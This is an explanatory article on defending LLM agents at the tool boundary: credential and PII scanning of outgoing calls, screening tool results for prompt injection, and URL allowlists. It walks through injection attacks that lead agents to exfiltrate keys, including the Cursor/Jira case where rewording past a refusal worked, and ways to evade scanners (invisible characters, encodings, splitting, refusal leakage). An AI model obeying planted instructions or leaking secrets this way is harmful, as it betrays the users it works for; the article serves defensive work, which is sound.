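# Data scanning, prompt-injection screening and URL allowlists at the tool boundary of LLM agents, mapped to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

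## What is the tool boundary of an LLM agent, and what can go wrong there?

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop and gives it tools, which are functions that search the web, download a page, read a mailbox, run a command or send a message. The model outputs a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. The tool boundary is the point where calls go out to outside systems and results come back.

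Text alone cannot open files or move money, so the damage an agent can do depends on what crosses this boundary. Developers can place a security layer there to inspect traffic in both directions. Such a layer commonly scans outgoing calls for personal data and credentials, screens incoming results for planted instructions, and checks the web addresses the agent tries to visit. The usual reference for the risks is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a community-written list of the most critical security risks in software that uses LLMs. OWASP (2026), an open security community, last revised the list on 3 August 2026.

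### The agent loop

For example, a purchasing assistant at a small company might have a mailbox tool, a search tool and a fetch tool that downloads any web page. When an employee asks it to compare suppliers of a machine part, the loop runs as follows.

1. The program sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model will work from: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, and the employee's request.
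2. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Here it might be the fetch tool with the address of one supplier's price page.
3. The program runs the tool and downloads the page.
4. The program appends the text of the page to the context, with a label that marks it as tool output.
5. The program sends the longer context back to the model, which issues another call or writes its final answer.

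Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize the same loop in *ClawGuard*. The history H is a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and a string of text. A tool call is a pair (t, q), where t is the tool and q is the argument string. The tool returns another string, o = t(q), and the agent appends the message (tool, o) to H. No step inspects o, so whatever the supplier has put on its page becomes part of the input the model uses to pick its next call, and it stays there for every later step.

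Tool descriptions are also text in the agent's context. Many agents get their tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. A malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which enters the context before the agent calls any tool, so a filter that checks only tool results will miss them. Zhao and colleagues found that models were much worse at resisting these injections. Five models without added defences withstood at least 92.78% of injections in web pages and local content, but on average only 62.10% of those in one benchmark of poisoned MCP tools.

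### Why data and instructions are hard to separate

SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database can never run the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that LLMs offer no way to apply such a remedy. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the tokens before it, and instructions are made of the same tokens as data such as a price list. He called the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges, and concluded that the flaw may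 never be completely fixed.

Developers label text by role and train models to obey text labelled as the user's but treat text labelled as tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how models represent text internally. They put different role labels around identical web text and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled real user messages as tool output. If the labels determined how the model represents text, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four open-weight models, it gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user and at most 20% that it came from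 a tool.

The same measurement predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file of secrets, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command scored as least like user text, and in 70% where it scored as most like user text. The probed models were of moderate size, and larger ones may separate roles more clearly. Still, the finding fits the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

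### Prompt injection, exfiltration and request forgery

Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and it ranks first on the 2026 OWASP list. In direct prompt injection, the user gives the model a hostile instruction, usually to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the system plants the instruction in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's screening software will approve it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct attacks and higher ones against attacks that came through tools and external content.

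The planted text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack placed its instructions in a plausible work email about a company restructuring and worked in half of the tests. OpenAI now compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, which means manipulating people with a believable story.

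Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. An agent can do this by email or through a plain web request, whose address can carry the data to whoever runs the server. Secrets can also leak without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* recounts a case, found by the security firm NordLayer, in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

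Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack older than LLMs, in which someone who cannot reach a company's internal machines gets one of the company's own servers to send the request. An agent's fetch tool is well suited to this because it often runs inside the company's network and requests whatever address the model supplies. An injected instruction can therefore make it request an internal administration page that outsiders can't open.

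### The lethal trifecta

Not every injection does harm. An agent that can only summarise public web pages has no private data to steal, so the worst a hostile page can cause is a bad summary. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. His warning is for users as well as developers, because people who combine MCP tools from different suppliers can give an agent all three without noticing. A single tool can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issue reports that anyone may write, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes.

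The purchasing assistant has all three, and some of its tools provide more than one. The mailbox holds private data and also brings in untrusted content, since anyone can send the company an email. The fetch tool brings in untrusted pages and also sends information out in every address it requests. OpenAI describes the same structure with two terms from conventional security analysis. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

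Willison advises removing one of the three capabilities. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, his running collection of such cases, Willison (2026) judges the outgoing channel generally the easiest to cut. A purchasing assistant can only partly give up that channel, because it must visit suppliers' sites to compare them. The practical question is how far the channel can be narrowed before the assistant stops being useful.

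### The threat model and a running example

A threat model states what a defender assumes about the attacker. At the tool boundary, the defender assumes that the user is honest and that the employee wants a supplier comparison. The attacker controls some of the content that the agent reads, but cannot edit the developer's instructions, call the tools directly or see the secret in advance. The attacker may know which defences are in place.

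Researchers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see the system prompt or the earlier conversation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, gave attackers more information in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants controlled one piece of external data, saw the conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. It is safer for a defender to assume the better-informed attacker, since an attacker can try again after each failure and learn something about the defences every time.

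An honest user also can't be relied on to notice an attack. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, and participants still succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of its list in September, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

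In an attack on the purchasing assistant, one supplier's page contains text that is invisible to human visitors and addressed to AI assistants. The text is an instruction to find an API key in the mailbox (a secret string that lets a program use the company's account with an online service) and to request an address on the attacker's server with the key attached. The assistant fetches the page while comparing suppliers, and the program adds the hidden text to the context along with the prices. If the model follows the instruction, its next calls search the mailbox and send the key to the attacker, while the employee still receives a normal-looking table of suppliers.

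Each of the three controls would interrupt this at a different step:

- Screening of tool results would examine the supplier's page before the program adds it to the context, and withhold or flag it if it found an instruction.
- Scanning of outgoing calls would look for strings in the format of an API key and stop the fetch call that carries one.
- URL validation would compare the requested address with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuse the attacker's server because it is not on the list.

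Real cases closely resemble this example. Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny print on a web page that posed as a software integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected cloud credentials from the user's files and sent them out through its browser. Criminals use the technique too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

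In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested whether a poisoned page could make an agent leak a secret. The agent had to summarise a page while holding a fake secret token that the task did not require, under a rule that forbade sending it anywhere except one trusted host. Its tools only recorded the arguments they were given. Rahman and Kim ran each attack with a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted a success only if the clean run kept the secret and the poisoned run leaked it. GPT-4o, an old model by now, leaked nothing under ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the page presented the secret as a routine technical part of the request, two of the wordings succeeded every time. Deleting the confidentiality rule barely changed the results (31.9% success with the rule, 38.1% without), which suggests that the model took the planted text for part of its task rather than weighing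 it against the rule.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment, measures this with a program that checks the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account. It does not use a second LLM as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. The choice affects the measured rate. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, an LLM judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised on average, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

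The number of attempts matters even more. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 figures from Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a separate test of browser agents in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Recent models are therefore far harder to hijack than those of 2024, but a success rate means little without details of the model, the attacks and the number of attempts.

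Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. It should be reported alongside the attack success rate, because a defence that blocks every tool call stops useful work as well as attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), placing the detector PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, while benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

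Three further measures describe a detector by itself. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads 10,000 pages, of which ten contain an injection, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches nine of the ten injections but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless pages. Its precision is therefore only about 8%, which means that about eleven in every twelve alarms are false. Raising the detector's threshold would remove some of those false alarms, but the detector would usually miss more attacks.

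## How are outgoing tool calls scanned for personal data and credentials, and what gets through?

A scanner checks each outgoing tool call, before it runs, for data that should not leave the organisation. Companies have long used the same approach, called data loss prevention, on email and file uploads. The scanner looks for credentials, such as passwords, API keys and session tokens, and for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses, card numbers and identity numbers. Most credentials are random-looking strings, while much PII looks like ordinary text, so the two need different detectors.

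A typical scan has five steps:

1. Extract every string from the call's arguments.
2. Normalise and decode the strings, so that a disguised value takes its usual form.
3. Match the result against a set of detectors.
4. Score each match by how likely it is to be real and how much harm a leak would do.
5. Allow the call, block it, redact the match, replace it with a reversible token, or ask the user.

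### Extracting and decoding the text

Tool arguments usually arrive as JSON, a text format in which one object can contain others. A scanner that checks only the obvious fields, such as the body of an email, will miss a credential in a file name or an optional comment. It should collect every string in the whole structure, including field names. It should also split web addresses into the host name, path and query string (the part after the question mark). When the purchasing assistant requests a supplier's price page, an injected instruction can make it put stolen data in any of these parts.

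Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same text into one form. Unicode includes full-width digits, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and invisible zero-width characters. A card number with an invisible character after each digit looks normal to a person, but a pattern for sixteen consecutive digits doesn't match it. A normaliser deletes the invisible characters and maps look-alikes to standard characters. A decoder then reverses common encodings, such as Base64, which writes any data in 64 ordinary characters, and the percent codes in web addresses. It has to repeat this, up to some limit, because a sender can layer encodings. The scanner should check the original text as well as each decoded version, since decoding can also destroy a match.

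In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested a system that replaces sensitive data with placeholders before it spreads through an agent, using detectors that did not normalise their input. They disguised personal data in 200 documents in eight ways. When they used zero-width characters, a rule-based detector missed 99.7% of the items it had previously caught, while a small classifier trained on labelled examples missed only 0.8% of those it had caught. Based on their results, Ma and colleagues call normalisation the easiest improvement, although they did not test it.

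### Key formats and checksums

Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes leaked keys easier to find. For example, an AWS access key ID usually consists of AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, can represent this as `\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b`. The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the braces set how many must appear. Each `\b` requires a word boundary, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character or the start or end of the text.

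JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which many websites use to keep users logged in, also have a recognisable start. A JWT begins with a JSON object encoded in Base64, which turns an opening brace, a quotation mark and a lower-case letter into text that starts with "eyJ".

Pattern-matching rules can miss a key because of the characters around it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from the scanners' own rules and placed them in different contexts. One scanner with 43 rules found at least 99.76% of the keys in ten contexts but only 52.33% when the key ended in a hyphen. A rule that ends in `\b` needs a word boundary after the key, and there is none between a hyphen and a closing quotation mark because neither is a word character. Two of the five affected rules missed the key entirely, and three matched a shortened version of it. Real keys rarely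 trigger the fault. In one affected format, one key in 64 does.

Mishra found a different defect in Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner. For six of the nine credential types it detects, Gitleaks accepts a key only if the next character is on a fixed list. A key in a query string may be followed by an ampersand where source code would have a quotation mark, so developers who move a source-code scanner to the tool boundary should test it again.

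The last digit of a card number is a checksum, which the Luhn algorithm verifies. Counting from the right, the algorithm doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number developers use to test payment software, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The remaining eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes.

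For any first 15 digits of a 16-digit number, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes the card-number checksum, so about one in ten random numbers passes. If the purchasing assistant sent 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers, the checksum would rule out about 900, and the scanner would wrongly flag the other 100 or so as card numbers. A scanner can reduce these false alarms by also requiring a known card prefix or a nearby word such as "card".

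### Entropy

Some keys have no fixed format. To find them, many scanners use Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, the sum runs over all distinct characters, and the result is in bits per character. A string of eight identical letters scores 0. The word "password" has seven distinct letters, one of which appears twice, and scores 2.75. No eight-character string can score above 3, so entropy barely separates a short random password from a word. Entropy works better on long keys, because 40 random letters and digits usually score well above 4.

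A high entropy score means that a string looks random, but many random-looking strings are not secret, such as UUIDs (long random identifiers) and file hashes (fixed-length fingerprints of a file's contents). A secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits and a file hash of the same length both score about 3.7, so no threshold can separate them. Scanners therefore often use entropy only as a fallback. In the 43-rule scanner, Mishra found that the fallback caught some of the keys that the faulty rules had missed but reported them at a lower severity, so a policy that blocks only severe matches could still let them through.

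### Names, places and other entities

Names and street addresses have no fixed format and the same entropy as ordinary text, but named-entity recognition can detect them. It uses a trained model to label words as people, places or organisations from their context, since "Jordan" could be any of the three. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio combines this with regular expressions for structured data such as identity numbers.

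Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Presidio, spaCy (the entity recogniser Presidio uses for names) and Qwen2.5-3B, a small LLM. They wrote 100 tidy synthetic examples and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, mixed languages or no punctuation. Presidio found every US Social Security number and IP address in both sets, but its recall for locations fell from 72.5% on tidy text to 45.7% on messy text. Many of the missed locations were unusual town names.

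The LLM found only 54.3% of the card numbers in messy text, mostly because it labelled the others as Social Security numbers, and the program that used its answers couldn't read 2.5% of them. At the tool boundary, a wrong label matters less than a complete miss, because either label could stop the call. An unreadable answer is more dangerous if the surrounding software treats it as "nothing found", so the scanning layer should hold the call when it gets one.

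### Known secrets and unnecessary data

Exact matching compares each outgoing string with a list of secrets that the operator has registered, so it doesn't rely on guessing their formats. The list preferably holds hashes, so that the scanner doesn't become a second store of the secrets. This is one of the few ways to find a password, which can be any string. The operator can also register common encodings of each secret in advance. False alarms are rare for long values, though a short password such as "summer" would match ordinary text. The main weakness is that the scanner misses any secret that isn't on the list, which probably includes an API key that a colleague once emailed to the purchasing department.

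Another approach uses an LLM to read the user's request and the proposed call, then remove whatever the task does not need. Such a minimizer could delete an API key from a price lookup without recognising it as a key, because the lookup does not need it. *CAPID* (2026) tested a similar judgement in question answering, where the model had to decide whether personal data was relevant to the question. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, from 51% to 93%, which still leaves about one judgement in fourteen wrong. The minimizer also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so a prompt injection can target it too.

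### Measured precision and recall

Secret scanners were mostly built for source code, and they can perform much worse elsewhere. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials exposed by live web applications. TruffleHog, the best conventional scanner, found 71 (36.6%). SecretSifter, which is designed to scan running applications, found 151 (77.8%). Claude Opus helped compile the list of credentials, so the list may omit some that the model missed.

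An LLM can help improve precision by sorting the matches that regular expressions produce. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used 3,000 such matches, half of them real secrets, so flagging everything would give a precision of 50%. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.985. As with injection detectors, precision would be lower in real traffic, where true cases are rarer. If one match in 100 were a secret and the model misjudged 1.5% of both secrets and harmless strings, precision would be about 40%.

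PII detection results depend as much on the test text as on the detector. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on tutoring messages full of numbers. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) compared several models, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter, on legal and medical documents. *REDACT* (2026) graded personal details by sensitivity and reported recall for each grade.

| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall | Source |
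|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Tidy examples | 0.755 | 0.893 | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Presidio | Messy examples | 0.744 | 0.780 | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tidy examples | 0.925 | 0.917 | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Messy examples | 0.920 | 0.787 | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring | 0.254 | 0.747 | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| Privacy Filter | Legal and medical | 0.250–0.271 | 0.640–0.671 | *GLiNER2-PII* |
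| Presidio | Highly sensitive details | not given | 0.07 | *REDACT* |

On the tutoring text, about three in four of Presidio's alarms were false because it mistook ordinary numbers for identifiers. It may well make similar errors on a purchasing assistant's calls, which are also full of part numbers, prices and quantities. *SurrogateShield* (2026) measured a precision of 50.78% for Presidio on dates of birth, because Presidio's recogniser flags every date. The very low recall in *REDACT* is more worrying because it concerns the details that would do the most harm if leaked. On the same details, GPT-4.1 reached a recall of 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.77.

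Published figures are also hard to compare because studies use different scoring rules. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted any overlap between the flagged text and the real item as a correct detection. *PIIBench* (2026) required the exact boundaries and the correct type, and Presidio scored highest of the eight systems with an F1 of only 0.1385. The general entity recognisers tested there scored zero on API keys and passwords, so a PII detector cannot replace a secret scanner.

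Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate is fairer. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares their recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary chatbot conversations. An operator can do the same with its own tool calls by running the scanner in log-only mode and setting the threshold from the results.

However, changing the threshold does not always change the outcome. Ma and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.30 to 0.80 on 256 prompts, and 12.5% of sensitive items were left exposed at each one. Their detector gave nearly all text either a very low or a very high score, and every item it caught scored above 0.80.

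### Blocking, redacting, replacing or asking

Blocking the call is the safest response to a confident match on a live credential, but a false alarm stops the task. Redaction removes only the matched text and lets the rest of the call through, which works unless the tool needs that text. Asking the user can resolve doubtful cases, though people who see many false alarms tend to start approving everything. A scanning layer can combine these responses. Zhao and colleagues' system, for example, redacts recognised keys and asks the user about arguments that appear to be encoded.

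Reversible tokens hide personal data while keeping it usable. The layer replaces a customer's name with a marker such as "PERSON_1", stores the pair in a table outside the model's context, and restores the name when an authorised tool needs it. In 1,124 test queries, *SurrogateShield* let no labelled personal data reach the LLM's provider and restored every substitute in the displayed answer. This tested restoring values for the user to read, but in an agent the layer must also decide which tools may receive the real value.

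Ma and colleagues studied when the layer should restore protected values, using 200 tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of agents that handle private information. When the layer restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of them were readable in the released text, compared with 1.6% when it waited for the authorised tool call. This difference follows almost directly from the design. The timing had less effect on the agent's own behaviour. Before the final restoration, the agent's actions contained 4.8% of the identifiers with early restoration and 2.7% with late restoration, compared with 13.7% without protection. Late restoration reduced helpfulness slightly, from 2.42 without protection to 2.26, as scored by the benchmark's LLM judge on a scale from 0 to 3.

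Realistic fake values worked less well than obvious markers, reducing helpfulness to 1.69 because the agent acted on them as if they were true. Markers also lowered helpfulness when the trained classifier was the detector, by 0.21 points on one agent model and 1.06 on another. The table of real values also gives attackers a new target. In the design that Ma and colleagues tested, a stolen session credential exposed the values of one session, while the master secret exposed the values of every session.

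Speed limits the choice of detector. In the same study, rule-based scans took less than a millisecond on average, a pipeline with a heavier recogniser took 192 milliseconds, and rewriting the text with an LLM took 4.9 seconds. A layer can therefore run the rules on every call and use the LLM only for uncertain or high-risk ones.

### Credentials leaked by agent skills

Secrets can also leak by routes that scanning a call's arguments does not cover. An agent skill is a downloadable package of instructions for the model and scripts for it to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling and ran 3,156 candidates in isolated containers. Each container held fake credentials with a unique marker, so any leak could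 be traced to a specific skill. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The true share may be higher, because the first keyword search excluded 8,343 skills from further testing.

The most common fault was leftover debugging code. A developer prints a token to check that a script works and forgets to delete the line. In an ordinary program the token would appear on the developer's screen or in a log, but agent software captures printed output and adds it to the model's context, where an attacker can extract it with an injected instruction. Printed and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) that Chen and colleagues attributed to negligence. They recommend removing recognisable credentials from program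 output before it enters the context, which in practice means running the credential scanner on tool results as well as tool calls.

Malicious skills are a bigger gap, because the tool call that starts a malicious script contains no secret, so scanning its arguments finds nothing. One skill offered weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker's server. The defence has to act on the script's own network traffic, for example by running the script in a sandbox that restricts outside connections.

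### The Jira and Cursor case

A 2025 case shows how a scanner can catch a leak that the model does not recognise. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can read tickets from the task tracker Jira through MCP. Many companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets, so a stranger can write text that a developer's agent will read.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes two attacks of this kind. In the first, the researcher openly asked for API keys in a ticket, and Cursor refused on security grounds. The researcher then reworded the ticket to ask about "apples", and Cursor found a JWT in the project's files and sent it out. Cursor could send the token in a comment on the ticket or in the URL of a web request. Willison points out that the ticket identified the "apple" by its first letters, "eyJ".

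The new wording hid the purpose of the request from the model but left the token unchanged. A scanner could have blocked the outgoing call by matching the token's format in the web address or the comment, without having to understand the ticket. Zenity Labs reported the problem to Cursor's developers, who called it a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content and to block the agent's access to sensitive files.

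The second attack would have been harder to catch. It made Cursor look outside the project for dummy AWS credentials and prepare a web request containing two values joined by an underscore. Regular expressions treat an underscore as a word character, so there is no word boundary after the access key ID and the rule `\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b` would miss it. A defender can fix this by replacing the final `\b` with a check that the next character is not a capital letter or digit. The secret access key, the other half of an AWS credential, has no fixed prefix, so a scanner needs entropy checks or exact matching to find it. In this test, Cursor was set to ask before acting, and the request did not go out automatically.

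### Encoded, paraphrased and split data

An attacker who knows about the scanner can tell the agent to change the data before sending it. Decoding handles standard encodings but not an invented code or a plain description of the data. When Ma and colleagues spelled out digits as words, 28.2% of the affected items got past their trained classifier. In their tests of the whole process, 8.1% of personal data stayed readable when the text was undisguised, and between 45.5% and 72.9% did under disguises that changed the spelling or how the text was divided into words. The layer can convert number words back into digits and hold text that it cannot decode, but it can't account for every rewording.

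Sensitive facts can sometimes be inferred even after identifiers are removed. A human reader judged whether this was possible in 102 text samples. It was possible in all of them without protection, and in 24% to 53% with protection, depending on the method. In a harder test, Ma and colleagues gave an LLM four possible values for each blank. It chose correctly for 64.0% of the values that their best detector had removed, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

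Splitting a secret over several calls defeats any scanner that checks each call separately. To catch this, the scanning layer can keep recent arguments for each destination, join them and scan the result. Exact matching can also search for fragments of a secret, since eight consecutive characters of a random key are very unlikely to appear by chance. An attacker can use even smaller fragments, or leak one letter at a time through the agent's choice of which address to visit.

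Limits on argument length and the number of calls restrict what an attacker can send through tool calls. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) proposes a monitor that rejects text arguments longer than 10,000 characters and limits each tool to 100 calls per session. It also limits free-text fields with names such as "comment" to 100 characters and optional text fields to 50, and it blocks known credential formats.

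These limits help against bulk theft, but a 40-character secret fits in one 50-character field, and 100 calls with one such field each could carry 5,000 characters. Fields that contain web addresses have no special length limit, and the monitor only logs them.

### Confidential text and necessary transfers

Much confidential information has no recognisable pattern. If the purchasing assistant told one supplier that a rival had offered £41 per part, the message would contain no credential and no personal data. An operator can register passages from sensitive documents and search for copies, but this would miss a paraphrase. The alternative is to track where information came from. Chinaei describes FIDES, an earlier system that attaches confidentiality labels to data and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. But an LLM can mix anything in its context into its next output, so once a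 confidential document is in the context, a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as confidential.

Other transfers contain sensitive data because the task requires it. A courier needs the customer's address, and a payment tool needs an account number. Even correct detection doesn't establish whether the transfer is proper, because that depends on the recipient. The layer can account for this by restoring a protected value only for recipients the user has named.

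Ma and colleagues tested this on 74 combinations of tasks and injections from AgentDojo in which the injection tried to send user data to an attacker. The attack succeeded in 74.3% of them without protection and 63.5% with the restriction, a difference that could be due to chance. The restriction did not stop the agent from obeying the injection, but in most cases the attacker would have received a placeholder.

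The recipient's address can be part of the attack. In one of Chinaei's examples, a contact record has a trustworthy name but an email address that an attacker supplied. His monitor blocks a message to that address because it tracks the origin of each field separately, but this works only if someone has already marked the address field as untrusted.

### Leakage through refusals

A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent request a protected file and the layer returns "permission denied". The agent has evidence that the file exists, because a missing file would have produced a different error. It can send that information to the attacker in a short email that contains no secret data. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. An attacker can also have the agent probe many files to learn which ones the system protects, or use a harmless tool such as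 a calculator to turn the results into numbers before sending them.

Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and links it to the next tool call, which it then blocks as possibly influenced by the refusal. In three constructed scenarios, one of them a leak through a refusal, it stopped every attack, while a simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session stopped none. Chinaei did not measure false alarms or run the monitor with a live agent, and he acknowledges that the rule can block harmless calls and miss an attack that comes a few steps later. One mistake may also halt the whole session, because each blocked call counts as a new refusal and the published procedure, taken literally, would then block the next call too.

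A simpler precaution is to return the same brief error whether a file is missing or protected, and to log the real reason where the agent cannot read it. The agent can still learn something by comparing calls that succeed with calls that fail. Ending the session after several refusals would limit how many such comparisons an attacker can make.

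## How are tool results screened for injected instructions?

Screening tool results can stop an attack earlier than scanning outgoing calls, which can stop an agent from sending a key only after it has begun following an attacker's instructions. Before the program adds a tool result to the context, a detector examines the text and returns a score or a verdict. The program then applies a policy to determine what the model receives. Detectors range from lists of patterns to a second LLM, and all of them depend on how the program prepares the text.

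### Preparing the text

The detector should scan exactly the text that the model will receive. A web page's HTML source contains the visible text along with comments, image descriptions and elements that the page's styling hides from visitors. If the fetch tool gives the model raw HTML but gives the detector only the visible text, an instruction in a comment reaches the model unscanned. A safer design converts each result once, scans the converted text and gives the model that same text.

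A PDF stores characters together with their position, size and colour, so a program that extracts the text also picks up white letters on a white background. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a PDF with an invisible instruction near its end. A scanned page or a screenshot stores no characters, so the screening layer must run optical character recognition (OCR) on it. A model that accepts images may still read faint or tiny text that the OCR program misses.

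For hidden characters and encodings, the layer can reuse the normaliser and decoder that it applies to outgoing calls. It should also handle Unicode "tag" characters, which mirror ordinary letters and digits but aren't displayed by most programs. An attacker can use them to write a sentence that a person can't see but a model may be able to read. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling and many emoji. But a long run of them in a price list is suspicious, so the layer should log it before deleting it.

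Removing markup can also reduce false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran detectors on harmless README files from GitHub, which are full of tables, badges and links. Stripping the markup cut the false positive rate of one detector, PIGuard, from 24.6% to 5.6%. On simulated tool results, removing the field names cut the rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about as many injections. The layer must also withhold the stripped parts from the model, since an attacker could put an instruction in a comment or a field name.

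Long results need splitting because many detectors accept only 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Some ignore everything after that limit unless the developer splits the text first. Splitting can divide an injection between two pieces, but overlapping the pieces avoids this for short injections. If each piece is 512 tokens long and a new one starts every 256 tokens, any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. A 10,000-token result then needs 39 pieces instead of 20. The layer usually gives the whole result the highest score of any piece, so each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

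Some systems save time by scanning only part of a result. *LivePI* (2026) describes a defence that checks sampled snippets of tool results and error messages. Checking error messages is sensible because an attacker who controls a server also controls its errors, but sampling can miss injections in the text it skips.

### Rules

The simplest detectors are regular expressions for phrases common in attacks, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They also work well on text that imitates the markers between system, user and tool messages, which ordinary pages rarely contain. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they miss paraphrased attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of his open-source tool prompt-shield on 8,276 attack prompts from three outside collections. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly overrode instructions, but only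 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked such wording.

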